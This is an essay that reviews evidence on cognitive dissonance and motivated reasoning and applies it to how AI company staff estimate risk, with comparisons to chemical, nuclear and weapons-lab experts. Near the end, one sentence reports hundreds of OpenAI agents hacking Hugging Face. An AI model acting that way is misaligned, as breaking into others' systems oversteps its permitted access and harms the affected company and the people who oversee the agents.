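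Other objections concerned details such as the short unrelated task that students did first, which might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that in ordinary life people have almost always just been doing something else, so an effect that a short task can remove would seldom occur outside a laboratory. Another critic complained in *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* that the report mentions no pilot test. The team had tried out 15 essay topics on students beforehand, though that is not the same as piloting the whole procedure.

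The replicators' strongest argument is that the older evidence is weak. Sleegers and colleagues listed 104 earlier studies that used the essay method and varied how much choice participants had. The median group size was 13.5 people, and none of the studies had preregistered its analyses. Detecting a typical effect in social psychology (0.43 standard deviations) takes about 86 people per group, but the largest group in the earlier studies had 70. If small studies are published mainly when they find an effect, a hundred of them can show an effect even when the true one is weak or absent.

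The Harmon-Joneses returned to the subject in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column carried by the site QOSHE. They stress that the replication confirmed one of its two predictions, that arguing for the policy would change opinions, and that thousands of experiments have tested the theory by other methods. They also ask why anyone would copy a 1983 article in which only one of two experiments had worked. These are fair reasons not to discard the theory over one method. Their suggestion that the best proof may come from an AI model is less persuasive. In the experiment they cite, GPT-4o changed its stated attitudes to fit an essay it had written, and changed them more when offered a choice, but its training data probably included many descriptions of this effect.

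### The flying saucer group

A well-known study of dissonance followed a doomsday cult. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue believers. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with paid observers and pretended to believe. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the group decided that its goodness had saved the world and began eagerly seeking converts, though it had previously avoided publicity.

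Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed archives in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. By Kelly's account, the group had been seeking converts well before December. One leading member, the physician Charles Laughead, had sent out press releases and lost his job for preaching to student patients. After the prophecy failed, the group soon broke up and Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted having "precipitated" the climactic events. Lyman adds in *The Spectator* that the 1956 book describes only about eight true believers, whereas Festinger's 1957 book describes 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

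Historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Kelly's focus on recruiting was a bit narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers after the prophecy failed. Martin spent later years channelling extraterrestrials under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly replies that Festinger and his co-authors set a stricter test, under which only continued belief in a reinterpreted December prophecy would count. Kelly seems to read their book correctly, although Gulyas' observation still fits the broader idea that people protect the beliefs they have given the most to.

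The Harmon-Joneses point out that the original authors expected beliefs to grow stronger only under five conditions: believers must hold the belief deeply, have taken steps that are hard to undo, face clear disproof, recognise it, and have fellow believers around them. The theory also did not imply that the effect would be permanent. But other groups should have met these conditions too, and Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions did not lead to more recruiting and often reduced it. The original study was not a strong test, because it observed one small group that included many undercover psychologists. Without that study, there is little reason to expect that a failed prediction will usually make believers more fervent.

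### Rival explanations

People's opinions can shift to match their actions for reasons other than discomfort. In *Self-Perception* (1967), Daryl Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they do. A student who praised a task for 1 dollar can conclude that she must have meant it, while one who was paid 20 dollars can attribute the praise to the money. Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess a participant's opinion. Their guesses matched the pattern of the real ratings, although they had no discomfort to relieve.

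Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tried to separate the two accounts in 1974 by giving students a harmless pill before the essay. Students who believed the pill would make them tense could blame it for any discomfort, and their opinions did not shift. Bem's self-perception theory doesn't explain why a pill would matter. But each group had only about ten students, according to Sleegers and colleagues' list. Under a compromise from 1977, self-perception operates when people argue for something they could nearly accept, and dissonance when they argue for something they reject. The evidence for it comes from groups of eight.

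Self-persuasion is an even simpler explanation, since someone who spends five minutes thinking up reasons for higher fees may find some of them good. This account fits the large replication best, because both groups that wrote arguments for the policy moved by about the same amount, regardless of how free they felt. Vaidis and colleagues think the students' discomfort still supports dissonance, since those who argued against their own view felt more conflicted and uneasy than those who wrote on other topics. But the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the policy afterwards, so the unease did not explain the shift. Writing things one disagrees with may just be unpleasant. The reports of discomfort are also harder to interpret because students gave them after stating their opinion, and those who had come round may have remembered less conflict.

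Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) covers a wider range of cases. Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion search their memory and weigh evidence in ways that favour it, but only as far as they could still convince a reasonable observer. In an earlier experiment by Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article linking caffeine to a disease that affects women, while men's coffee drinking made no difference to how they judged the article. Economists have since built similar trade-offs between comfort and accuracy into formal models.

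| Explanation | What starts the change | Is discomfort needed? | When the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Conduct or facts that clash with a belief | Yes | When there is no outside excuse |
| Self-perception | Seeing one's own conduct | No | When the earlier opinion was weak |
| Self-persuasion | Thinking up arguments | No | When good arguments come easily |
| Motivated reasoning | Wanting a conclusion to be true | No | When the evidence is ambiguous |

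Motivated reasoning can begin before a person has done anything inconsistent, as long as they have a stake in the answer. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the file of a real motorcycle accident case, assigned them the role of plaintiff or defendant, and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close. When participants knew their role before reading, plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than defendants'. When they learned it only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Most of the bias seems to have arisen while participants were reading the evidence.

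### Debaters who did not choose their side

*Self-Persuasion* (2022), by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele, studies international debating competitions, where participants have more practice in arguing and more reason to care about the result than students in a laboratory. Organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to defend or attack a motion. Because debaters cannot choose a side they already believe in, any later difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment. This makes the study the closest thing to a clean test of whether having to defend a position changes belief.

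Debaters' beliefs moved towards the factual claims that suited their side, and they grew more confident in the strength of its position. The shifts were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after the debate, in which everyone spent about an hour hearing the best case that skilled opponents could make. They also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was raised tenfold, so the debaters were probably not just claiming to agree with their side, which would have cost them money.

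The classic version of dissonance theory doesn't easily explain this finding. A debater who says things she doesn't believe can justify it by the organisers' instructions, so she should feel little need to change her mind. Self-persuasion and motivated reasoning explain the result more easily. Debaters spend their preparation time looking for arguments on one side, and they have a reason to want those arguments to be good, since a speaker who believes a case may argue it better. The study followed people through a competition, so it can't show whether years of defending one position would change their views more, or whether they would get used to it and stop being affected.

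### What is still safe to assume

It is still reasonable to assume that arguing for a position tends to move people towards it. The large replication and the debating study both found this with random assignment, in very different settings. The effect is modest on average, about half a point on a nine-point scale in the replication, so a person's role should rarely turn firm opposition into support, though it could change a close judgment.

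It is also reasonable to believe that inconsistency feels unpleasant. Buttlar and colleagues, who include Vaidis, think the theory needs better methods but has not been refuted. They note that research on the "meat paradox", the conflict in people who care about animals and eat them, has held up in a registered replication. The evidence that this unpleasant feeling causes people to change their minds is much weaker. There is no longer good reason to rely on the textbook rule that people change their opinions more when they acted freely, at least when experimenters vary freedom by reminding some people that they may refuse.

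## How belief in an employer's strategy can shift a risk estimate

Maya, the hypothetical engineer at a safety-branded company, believes that AI may kill everyone, that she is helping to build it, and that she is a decent person. These beliefs are hard to reconcile. If defending her job gradually changes one of them, it will probably be the one she can change most easily.

### Ways out of the conflict

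Maya has at least six ways to make her beliefs fit together. She can take the first four without changing anything she does.

| Way out | What Maya comes to think or do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Lower world risk | AI is less dangerous than she feared | Her colleagues and the company's leaders keep saying it is dangerous |
| Lower own-model risk | The danger comes from other developers or later systems | Test results and incidents may contradict her |
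| Think better of the company | Her employer makes the world safer | Very little, since nobody can observe the world without it |
| Lean on the counterfactual argument | Someone else would do her job if she left | She has to see her own work as replaceable |
| Campaign for a slowdown | She builds AI and also works to restrain it | She still builds it every day |
| Resign | She stops building it | She loses colleagues, influence and perhaps money |

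Thinking well of the company is easy to confuse with the counterfactual argument that "someone else would do it." That argument requires only that an engineer's resignation would change nothing, so she can make it while regarding her employer as no better than its rivals. In a comment on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, OpenAI's Leo Gao reports that colleagues extend the argument to the whole company, saying that if OpenAI stopped, another company would carry on. To think well of the company, an engineer has to believe that its disappearance would make the world more dangerous. The two views are awkward to hold together, because an engineer whom anyone could replace can't take much credit for her company's good influence.

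*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Jacob Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI. The post concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. That is probably right about the danger of AI, but they seem to disagree about whether Anthropic's presence reduces that danger, which is also a question of fact.

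Coxon resigned and gave up his Anthropic shares to do so, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, so he was no longer an employee when he called Coxon's account broadly accurate. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he is joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

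People who resign can also have motives for their beliefs. Someone who has given up a fortune in shares has a motive to believe that leaving was necessary.

### What commitment should distort most

A developer that exists to make AI safer would have little to do if world risk were close to zero. Lowering her estimate of world risk would relieve some of Maya's discomfort, but it would also remove her main reason for working there. She can keep that reason if she instead lowers her estimate of own-model risk or thinks better of her employer.

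Commitment to a safety-branded company should therefore distort employees' estimates of the risk from its models, and of the difference the company makes, more than their estimates of the risk from AI worldwide. At a company that treats AI as an ordinary product, employees could most easily justify their work by lowering their estimate of the worldwide risk. Gao's guess that most OpenAI staff don't take extinction seriously fits this, although Gao attributed it to indifference.

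A high p(doom) among Anthropic's staff is therefore poor evidence that commitment hasn't affected their judgment. Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon combined an extinction risk above 10% with the view that Anthropic is trying its best. This fits the prediction, but an unbiased person would say the same if AI is dangerous and Anthropic is careful. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger also said the company is "not clearly on track to" solve alignment for superintelligence. Someone mainly concerned with protecting an employer's reputation would probably have left that out.

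The most detailed inside account of this kind of bias is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. One reason Zarkesh gives for leaving is no longer being confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. But Zarkesh still believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

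Zarkesh worries that good intentions can justify too much. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to defend. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind. In Zarkesh's account, the company first doubted whether it should make models more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

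According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, the letter gives the example of OpenAI publishing data from the first stage of its model training. Anthropic was more inclined to see this as a competitive tactic than as a sincere attempt to cooperate. If OpenAI had been sincere, Anthropic would have had to reconsider whether its own racing helped anyone. Zarkesh calls this motivated reasoning and says it is hard to notice among clever, well-meaning colleagues who share the same bias.

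This account is based on one person's memory. In the three months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety people and journalists, who may have been as persuasive as Zarkesh's former colleagues were. A company can also have good reasons to change its strategy when its rivals catch up. According to DoNews, Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real spending on safety, including bringing in outside evaluators and delaying the training of its next model.

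### Choosing a comfortable belief

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled this kind of self-deception in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe, have some control over it (for example, by choosing what to read), and tend to keep a belief once they adopt it. FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) summarises their main example, in which workers take a hazardous job because it pays well. Constant fear is unpleasant, so the workers come to believe the job is safe. When safety equipment later becomes available, they don't buy it, even if it is worth the price. Akerlof and Dickens concluded that a law requiring the equipment could make such workers better off.

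A simplified version, which is not their own set of equations, shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a person suffers fear in proportion to the risk they believe in, and also pays for being wrong:

total cost = f × believed risk + k × (believed risk − true risk)²

Here f is the cost of fear per unit of believed risk, and k measures how costly errors are. As the person lowers the believed risk, each further step saves the same amount of fear but adds more to the cost of error than the last one did. The total is lowest where the two balance:

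believed risk = true risk − f ÷ (2k)

If f is 0.4 and k is 5, belief falls short of the truth by 0.4 ÷ 10 = 0.04, so the person believes a true risk of 10% to be 6%. This belief gives a total loss of 0.032, with 0.024 from fear and 0.008 from error. Believing the truth would give a loss of 0.040, all from fear, and believing that there is no risk would give a loss of 0.050, all from error. The person is therefore best off with partial self-deception.

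The distortion grows as k shrinks, that is, as a person's belief matters less to their decisions. *The Economics Of Illusion* (Akerlof, 1989) applies this reasoning to voting. One voter has almost no effect on the result, and so has almost no incentive to use information without bias. Similarly, an engineer with no say over releases loses very little by being wrong about a model, but if thousands of colleagues make the same mistake, nobody may object when the company releases a dangerous model.

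The formula applies to all three of Maya's beliefs, and the numbers are again invented. High world risk frightens her, which counts as −0.4 per unit, but it also gives her work a purpose, which counts as +0.3.

| Belief | f | k | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World risk | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 2.5 | 2 points too low |
| Own-model risk, if Maya has no say over releases | 0.4 | 5 | 4 points too low |
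| Own-model risk, if Maya approves releases | 0.4 | 20 | 1 point too low |
| Company difference | 0.4 | 2.5 | 8 points too favourable |

The estimate of world risk shifts little only because a sense of purpose offsets most of the fear. Without that offset, it would shift by 8 points too, since one person's p(doom) guides few practical decisions. The main prediction therefore depends on staff finding meaning in the danger. This is plausible for people who joined a company to reduce that danger, but much less so for those who joined for the pay. Under the formula, people who approve releases may be less biased than their colleagues, though they may also feel guiltier about a bad outcome, which would raise f.

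There is some evidence against a strong version of the model. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers in more dangerous industries perceive more risk, and that those who perceive it receive extra pay. Workers in hazardous jobs evidently don't just convince themselves that they are safe. But the finding is consistent with a moderate bias. If everyone underestimated their risk by 4 points, people in riskier jobs would still report higher risks.

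### When denial spreads through a company

In Akerlof and Dickens' model, each worker deceives himself independently of the others. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) examines when people in an organisation will copy one another's denial. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term in 1972 for a pattern he saw behind disastrous government decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Everyone in Bénabou's model works on the same project and receives the same news about its prospects. After bad news, each person can accept it and stop working, or ignore it and carry on in good spirits. Each person's outcome depends partly on what the others do. Nobody has private information, so people can't learn anything by watching their colleagues, and denial spreads only because of how people feel about the future.

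Whether denial spreads among staff depends on how the actions of those in denial affect their colleagues. Bank staff who keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession still do their colleagues some good. Their optimism makes the true situation less bleak and therefore easier to face, which limits the spread of denial. If the staff are making reckless loans that could bankrupt the bank, their optimism makes the true situation worse, so their colleagues have more to fear from the facts and a stronger reason to ignore them. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

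A group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − q) × (H − L) < (1 − a) × (−L)

where q is the chance of good news, H and L are the project's value after good and bad news, and a is the share of a person's outcome that depends on their own effort. Suppose that q is 0.9, H is 1, L is −1 and a is 0.2, so that colleagues determine most of what happens to each person. The left side is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so both outcomes are possible. Suppose also that effort costs 0.1, denial costs nothing and people don't discount the future. Anyone who gives hopeful feelings between 19% and 30% as much weight as the outcome itself will then face the facts if their colleagues do, and ignore them if their colleagues do. If a were 0.95, the right side would be only 0.05, and the group could no longer settle into either state.

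Two equally thoughtful workforces could therefore react to the same bad test result in opposite ways. Bénabou expects the most trouble where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and where people depend heavily on one another's judgment and can't easily leave. Frontier AI companies meet the first condition. Their engineers can easily find other jobs, but may have shares they can't yet sell and a reputation tied to the company. Bénabou points out that Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock and mostly never moved it, although they could have done so at nearly any time. Since they lost their own savings this way, their confidence in the company was probably sincere.

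The temptation to deny world risk applies to everyone, including Anthropic's critics, because changing jobs gives no protection against extinction. Unlike other people, staff also have money, reputation and self-respect that depend on their employer. This is a second reason to look for bias in their estimates of own-model risk and company difference before looking for it in their estimates of world risk.

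Bénabou also finds that realism and denial tend to spread from leaders to subordinates, because a manager's mistakes usually hurt subordinates more than their mistakes hurt the manager. Anthropic's leaders say publicly that AI could be catastrophic and that Anthropic is right to build it, so staff could absorb both beliefs from them.

Bénabou argues that organisations gain from protecting dissent in advance, because once bad news arrives, everyone may want to silence whoever brings it. It is a good sign that Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs after siding with Coxon. But they sided with him on the danger of AI, which their chief executive also accepts. A harder test would be how colleagues treat someone who says at work that Anthropic makes the world more dangerous.

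All of this is theory when applied to AI companies. Bénabou relies on case studies of failed organisations, which can't show how often equally optimistic organisations succeed.

### Can every company be the safest?

If all the staff at three equally large rival companies say that theirs is the safest, at least two-thirds of them are wrong, because at most one company can be the safest. This looks like proof of bias, even to someone who knows nothing about the companies' models.

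The argument works for the claim "my company is the safest", but many staff may instead be claiming that their company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. The commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* worried about this belief but also thought it unclear how wrong it is.

An invented example shows why. World risk would be 10% if Company A did all frontier work, 15% if Company B did it and 20% if Company C did it. Each does a third, so the risk is 15%. The effect of removing one company depends on who takes over its work:

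| Company that disappears | World risk if the other two share its work | World risk if a newcomer rated at 30% takes its place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17.5% | 21.7% |
| B | 15% | 20% |
| C | 12.5% | 18.3% |

If the remaining companies would divide up the work of one that closed, only A's staff can correctly say that their company lowers world risk. If a reckless newcomer would replace it, the staff of all three can correctly say so. They could also all be wrong if each additional competitor makes the others hurry. DoNews reports that Zarkesh believes pressure from Anthropic may push OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

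Even the simpler claim that one's own company is the safest may not be mistaken, because "safe" means different things to different people. Some fear losing control of AI, others fear a few people using it to take power, and others fear terrorists using it. If a different company handles each risk best, and people join the one that best handles the risk they fear most, then they can all correctly say, without bias, that they work at the safest company.

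Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking staff at all three companies about a specific harm, such as how likely each company's model is to help a novice make a biological weapon. Differing values shouldn't affect the answers. If each group still rates its own model safest, most of them are wrong, but not necessarily because of motivated reasoning. Van den Steen showed that people who compare employers honestly and choose the one that looks best will also tend to overrate it.

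### Reasons to exaggerate the danger

Motives can also raise estimates of world risk. Someone who has spent ten years studying how AI could destroy humanity would find it painful to learn that it can't. A high risk also brings safety researchers attention and makes their work feel important. In the simplified formula, if purpose counts for 0.6 with Maya and fear still counts for 0.4, f becomes −0.2, and her estimate of world risk is 4 points too high. This may also help explain Marks' impression that senior Anthropic staff worry more, since they may have given the most to the mission.

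Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports a similar charge against the companies from sceptics, who see talk of a threat to humanity as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the fears he described were a "marketing stunt".

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes another possible motive. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to want public favour, and to set the terms of their own safety rules, as they prepared to sell shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that talk of unproven threats suits the industry because it draws attention away from existing harms, such as military AI that kills people. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

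Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Both replies have some merit, because Anthropic took its position before it planned to sell shares, and a pause costs money. Neither is conclusive, because a company can hold a position for years and profit from it the whole time, especially if the rules it wants would be harder for smaller rivals to follow.

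The charge is also mostly about what companies say, and a profitable statement can be sincere. It is least convincing when applied to individuals who make sacrifices for their views. Coxon gave up shares that might have risen in value if his warnings had impressed investors. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence would be poor advertising, though a cynic could say that it makes the technology sound even more powerful.

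Staff might say publicly that AI is dangerous and that their own company is careful either as marketing or because their commitment has changed their beliefs. An anonymous survey would help to distinguish the two. Staff who were only repeating a sales message would have little reason to do so anonymously, while those whose beliefs had changed would give the same answers as in public.

### When a motive explains too much

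Finding a motive for someone's risk estimate is no reason to think the estimate is wrong, because critics can find a motive for any estimate. They can say that an employee who gives a low estimate is protecting her salary and her conscience, or that one who gives a high estimate is making her job sound important. They can also suspect outsiders, since a professor may resent the companies' influence and a campaigner's work depends on there being a danger.

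Experiments show that what people want to be true can bias their beliefs. Bénabou cites a study by Mayraz (2011), who assigned participants to be buyers or sellers at a future price and paid them for predicting it accurately. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high price or a low one. Eil and Rao (2011) told people how they ranked in intelligence and attractiveness, and found that they responded too little to bad news. People who received a randomly assigned rank showed no such bias.

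In these experiments, the researchers knew the evidence and could vary what people had at stake. No one has done this inside an AI company, where the staff with the most at stake often also have the most information. Benton writes that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and thinks this is partly luck. A committed employee could credit the same record to Anthropic's precautions. Examining their motives can't settle who is right, but a detailed record of near misses at both companies might.

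## Staff risk judgments in nuclear, chemical and other firms

Chemical companies, nuclear power stations and weapons laboratories have employed experts on their own hazards for decades. Researchers have asked many of these experts how dangerous the hazards are and compared their answers with those of similarly trained people working elsewhere. At Google and Ford, employees placed bets on how well their company would do, so researchers could check their optimism against what happened.

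### Toxicologists in three countries

Toxicologists judge whether substances poison people or cause cancer, and they work for chemical companies, universities and government agencies. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) reports a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than the others did, and the paper calls this an "affiliation bias". *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) describes a 1993 survey that repeated many of the questions with 150 Canadian toxicologists. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) describes a British version from 1994 with 312 respondents.

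In all three countries, the researchers asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain to cause cancer in humans. The table gives the share who agreed:

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government | Gap between universities and industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% | 27 points |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% | 16 points |
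| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% | 10 points |

The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and chance could explain either the Canadian or the British gap alone. The pooled gap is about 12 points, just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

A more general question produced a different pattern. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. When the question specified that the animals had developed cancer, agreement fell to 30% in industry and rose slightly to 39% among academics. Neil and colleagues found the same reversal in the United States, where industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but less when the animals had developed cancer.

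This looks like motivated reasoning, but the doubt also has a technical basis. Laboratories give animals very large doses, and 86% of the British respondents thought that animal cancer studies overstate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. People who test products for a living may give this problem more weight. Agreement also fell by 15 points among British government toxicologists, who have no product to sell, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain the whole drop among those in industry.

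The British toxicologists also rated 29 everyday and industrial hazards. For six of them, academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry staff to call the risk moderate or high. Chemical or drug companies have an obvious interest in three of these: prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work. The other three were nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. A chemical company has no reason to defend suntanning, so part of the gap seems to come from a general difference in how strictly the two groups judge risk, rather than from bias towards one's own industry.

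People who are relaxed about risk may be more willing to take industry jobs, which would be a selection effect. The groups also differed in their share of women, who made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of the industry staff. Women rated nearly every hazard as more serious than men did, but this can explain only a little of the gap between the groups. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call a hazard serious, the difference in the share of women would produce a gap of only 3 points.

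Managers may be even less worried about risk. Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers at a major British chemical company and found that they saw lower risks than the British toxicologists did. The managers had more at stake in the company's success, but they may also have risen to the top because they were comfortable with the business. With so few managers, all from one company, the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

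None of these surveys can separate selection from the effect of joining, because each questioned people once, after they had taken their jobs. Slovic and colleagues warn that people who work for different types of employer also differ in experience. In Canada, academics did more research, while industry toxicologists did more product testing and were more involved in managing risks.

### Nuclear scientists and plant workers

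In *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear waste. Those at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Life scientists also saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences by employer held regardless of field. Those differences were statistically significant, although even modest differences can be in a sample this large.

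The sample was almost certainly the one that Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues described in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, made up of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico. About 70% of those contacted replied, roughly twice the rate in the toxicology surveys. The federal government produced and stored nuclear materials in both states, and its waste had caused intense political conflict there. This may explain why federal scientists saw less danger than scientists working for the states, although neither group worked for a profit-making company. Loyalty to an institution, or familiarity with its work, could therefore affect risk judgments even where nobody owns shares.

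Sjöberg suggests in *Risk perception and credibility* that experts in a field such as nuclear power may have formed their opinion of its risks before entering it, and entered partly because of that opinion. Sjöberg cites research that found strong differences between high school students on different lines of study. Students who have not yet had a job can't have absorbed an employer's views. If selection starts this early, comparing nuclear engineers with other engineers would miss some of it.

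*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* found that 428 employees of one plant rated nuclear plants as safer, and a serious accident as less likely, than the public did. The employees knew more about reactors than most people do and had chosen to work beside one. The comparison can't show how much each of these contributed to their ratings.

Differences among plant workers are more informative, because all of them accepted a job there. At two Swedish power stations, 236 employees in ten occupations judged the radiation risks of their work to be about average compared with other risks. Those who knew less about radiation thought it riskier, but general anxiety made no difference. The simplest explanation is that learning about radiation reassures people, in which case staff confidence partly reflects knowledge. But those who knew most may also have had safer jobs or longer careers.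 Temporary workers hired through outside contractors were among the least satisfied with safety, and they may have had worse conditions as well as less loyalty to the plant.

A second study of the 428 employees, *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management* (1995), measured how they felt about the plant's leaders. Employees who trusted top management more also considered the plant safer and accepted the organisation's goals more fully. Trust may lead people to believe reassurances about safety. Equally, employees who see careful work every day may come to trust their managers because of it.

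### Weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories may be the organisations most like safety-branded AI companies, since their staff build something extremely dangerous in the belief that it protects people. *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994) surveyed 1,226 technical staff at four national laboratories and compared them with 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group critical of nuclear weapons, and 1,301 members of the public.

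Three of their measures correspond roughly to world risk, own-model risk and company difference:

| Belief | Laboratory staff compared with UCS members | Laboratory staff compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of nuclear war, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons | 0.4 standard deviations higher | 0.4 standard deviations higher |
| Risk from making, storing and handling American weapons, including accidental or unauthorised use | 1.5 standard deviations lower | 1.6 standard deviations lower |
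| Agreement that nuclear weapons helped preserve the American way of life | 82% against 40% | 82% against just over half |

Compared with outsiders, laboratory staff considered the world more dangerous, and their country's own weapons much safer and much better for the world. This matches the pattern predicted for committed staff at a company that presents itself as safety-focused, but their view would also be correct if the world was dangerous and the weapons were well designed.

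Jenkins-Smith and colleagues suggest that laboratory staff may have known more about the weapons' safeguards. Their data give some support to this, because in both groups, scientists who claimed more knowledge of nuclear technology saw less risk in managing the weapons. Among UCS members, perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.16 points with each step up a seven-point knowledge scale. Going from the bottom of the knowledge scale to the top would therefore lower perceived risk by about 1 point, so self-rated knowledge explains at most a third of the 2.9-point gap between UCS members and laboratory staff. However, laboratory staff may have had secret information that no UCS member could learn, and people judge their own expertise poorly.

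The researchers chose the UCS because they expected its members to be critical, so laboratory staff would probably differ less from neutral scientists. Two of the four laboratories did not normally do weapons research, which may have weakened any effect of the mission. Sandia, one of the other two, paid for the survey.

*From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) used answers from the same two kinds of scientist to study how they moved from a belief about the effects of low radiation doses to a recommended safety standard. Erring on the side of caution was common in both groups, even though the laboratory staff saw less danger in the weapons.

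Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, declined to take part in the 1994 survey, but Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear campaigner, had studied its staff in the late 1980s. *Nuclear Rites* (1996) reports that the weapons scientists included liberals as well as conservatives, and that many had come for interesting physics and good equipment rather than out of enthusiasm for the bomb. They came to share a belief that the laboratory designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them.

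Gusterson writes that newcomers took on this outlook gradually, as they gained security clearance, learned to keep secrets and worked on nuclear tests. He saw the tests as rites of initiation that also gave scientists a sense of mastery over the weapons. People mostly dealt with moral doubts in private, and the secrecy of the work made open discussion harder.

*Nuclear Rites* is better evidence than any of the surveys that joining changes people's views, because people with different politics ended up with a similar view of their work. But it can't rule out selection. Physicists who thought weapons work was wrong could apply elsewhere, and those who agreed to come may have been half persuaded already. Gusterson also relied on scientists' memories of what they believed before they arrived, and years at the laboratory could have altered those memories.

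### Bets on the company's future

Surveys can show that people disagree, but not who is right. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) measured error directly, using contracts on future events traded by employees at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. A contract might pay 1 unit if Gmail reached a target for new users and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.70 meant traders together put the chance at 70%. If a hundred such contracts sold at 0.70 and only 60 paid out, the traders were 10 percentage points too optimistic.

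Employees did not risk their own money. Google gave them an artificial currency that they could convert into raffle tickets, with prizes worth about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Ford offered a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch rewarded its best traders only with publicity.

Traders at Google and Ford overpriced outcomes that were good for their company. At Google the bias was modest, and prices were still roughly accurate overall and more accurate than the forecasts of the company's own experts. The bias was larger in Ford's markets on possible new features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, where employees bet on whether focus groups would show enough interest. Features priced below 0.70 did substantially worse than their prices implied, and features that employees disagreed about seem never to have attracted enough interest.

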